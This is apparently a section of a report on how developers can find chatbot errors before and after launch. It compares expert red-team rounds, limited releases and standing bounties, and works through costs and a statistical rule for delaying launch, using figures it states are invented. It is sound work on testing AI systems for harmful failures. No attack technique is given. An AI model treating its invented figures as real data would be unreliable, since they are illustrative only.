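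### Experts, early users or a standing bounty

A developer could first release the model to a small share of its users instead of inviting experts. Users would ask far more questions than the experts, but they are worse at spotting errors. Suppose an absurd answer appears once in every 100,000 questions, and one in 100 people who see it reports or posts it. The figures below are invented and cover two weeks.

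| Who uses the model | Questions | Times the answer appears, on average | Reports or posts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 experts, 400 questions each | 9,600 | 0.1 | Up to 0.1 |
| 10,000 early users, 40 questions each | 400,000 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 100 million users, 40 questions each | 4 billion | 40,000 | 400 |

The early users would almost certainly see the answer, but there is only about a 4 per cent chance that any of them would report it. After the full launch, hundreds of users would report it. An error can therefore pass through a trial on real searches and still spread widely on social media within a week.

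Experts choose questions that are likely to produce errors, so the first row understates what they can find in their own subject. The row is more realistic for an error like the advice about rocks. A limited release is more likely to find errors if the developer, with early users' permission, uses software to search their conversations for doubtful answers instead of waiting for complaints.

| Arrangement | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Who is exposed before the correction |
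|---|---|---|---|
| Invited round before launch | Errors that only a specialist would recognise | Rare questions and changes made after the round | Only the testers |
| Limited release | Failures in ordinary use | Plausible errors that users believe | The early users |
| Standing bounty across versions | New errors and old ones that return | Errors that nobody has a reason to look for | Everyone |

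Any of these arrangements would probably have revealed the problem with Gemini's pictures. An invited round suits the liver tests better than a limited release does, and a standing bounty would also have covered the later versions of AI Overviews. Even a perfect round before launch would not be enough for a product that searches the web, because somebody can publish a misleading page the next day.

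The most sensible combination is an invited round before a major launch, followed by a standing bounty for the same experts. OpenAI's biology programme already moves its approved testers from one model to the next, so the developer doesn't have to recruit and check new people each time. A limited release can run between the two, but the developer should treat anything it shows to thousands of users as public.

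### An illustrative programme

Suppose a developer plans to launch a chatbot in eight weeks. The developer invites eight clinicians and pharmacists, eight lawyers, and eight people who study discrimination in hiring and housing. It has already checked their credentials and agreed on terms with them. The figures are invented, except for the rewards, which follow the earlier example of paying for the first report and for the best evidence.

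| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Experts test a frozen copy, and staff make the first checks as reports arrive |
| 3 | Specialists finish their reviews and hear appeals |
| 4–6 | Engineers make corrections |
| 7 | Reviewers test the version intended for launch with fresh questions |
| 8 | The developer decides whether to launch, restrict some uses or wait |

Each expert works for 20 hours and sends two reports, for a total of 48. The first check removes 12 that lack evidence or describe flaws that do not recur. Specialists accept 24 of the remaining 36, but six of the accepted reports are duplicates, so the developer learns of 18 different flaws. It rates four as high severity, eight as medium and six as low. Engineers try to correct the 12 high- and medium-severity flaws, and the developer adds the six low-severity ones to its list of known issues.

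| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' fees | 24 people × 20 hours × $100 | $48,000 |
| Rewards | 18 × $600 for first reports, plus 6 × $300 for the best evidence where there were duplicates | $12,600 |
| First checks | 48 reports × 1 hour × $50 | $2,400 |
| Specialist reviews | 36 reports × 2 reviewers × 2 hours × $100 | $14,400 |
| Third opinions | 10 reports × 2 hours × $100 | $2,000 |
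| Appeals | 4 appeals × 3 hours × $100 | $1,200 |
| Tests of the corrections | 3,000 answers × 2 minutes, or 100 hours × $100 | $10,000 |
| Programme manager | 2 months × $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $120,600 |

The 3,000 answers are made up of 200 for each of the 12 corrections and 600 to check that other answers have not become worse. Reviewing the reports takes 224 hours, and these tests bring the total to 324. The total excludes computing and the engineers' time. Without the manager, the programme costs $90,600. This is within the $50,000 to $500,000 that Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 for trying out a safety bounty, which also excludes project managers' time.

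Each flaw costs $6,700 to find and check, although the reward for reporting it is only $600. If the experts found half as many flaws, the cost per flaw would nearly double, because the developer pays most of the money whatever they find. But the developer would learn which subjects eight specialists had searched without success. To estimate how many flaws remained, it would have to split each group into two independent teams and compare their findings, which this schedule does not include.

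Before testing starts, the developer should publish its rule for delaying the launch, while nobody knows whether the rule will require a delay. After a bounty opens to the public, a reporter has to show that the failure rate exceeds the developer's claim. Before launch, it makes more sense for the developer to show that the rate is below it. For example, if the model card promises that at most 5 per cent of answers about drug interactions will be wrong, reviewers could ask 200 fresh questions after the correction, and the developer would have to show from the answers that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

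| Wrong answers | What the result suggests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | The true rate is probably below 5% | Allow the use and publish the result |
| 5–15 | The sample is too small to tell | Restrict the use and test more questions |
| 16 or more | The true rate is probably above 5% | Restrict the use until engineers correct it |

A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5 per cent would pass this test only 2.6 per cent of the time. The test would also often fail good models. One with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would pass only 63 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions and a similar standard of proof, that model would almost always pass, so a developer that wants to avoid needless restrictions has good reason to pay for larger samples.

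For errors that could kill someone, 5 per cent is too high. To show with the same confidence that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of answers, the model would have to answer 299 questions without making it once.

A restriction might make the chatbot decline questions about drug interactions and direct people to a pharmacist. Reviewers would need to test the restriction too, including with brand names and misspellings. The developer should delay the launch if the restriction fails, or if the flaw affects so many uses that no restriction could contain it. The developer can contain a bias in ranking job applicants by making the chatbot refuse to rank them. But a tendency to give worse advice to users with certain names could appear in any conversation, so the developer would have to correct it before launch.

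Eight weeks is longer than Google took to release its last four models. For a smaller update, the developer could skip the new search and rerun the 2,400 questions about known flaws. If software checked the answers and flagged 5 per cent as doubtful, specialists would need about four hours to read those 120. The developer would have to keep the questions out of its training data, replace some of them regularly in case they leaked, and have specialists read a sample of the answers the software passed.
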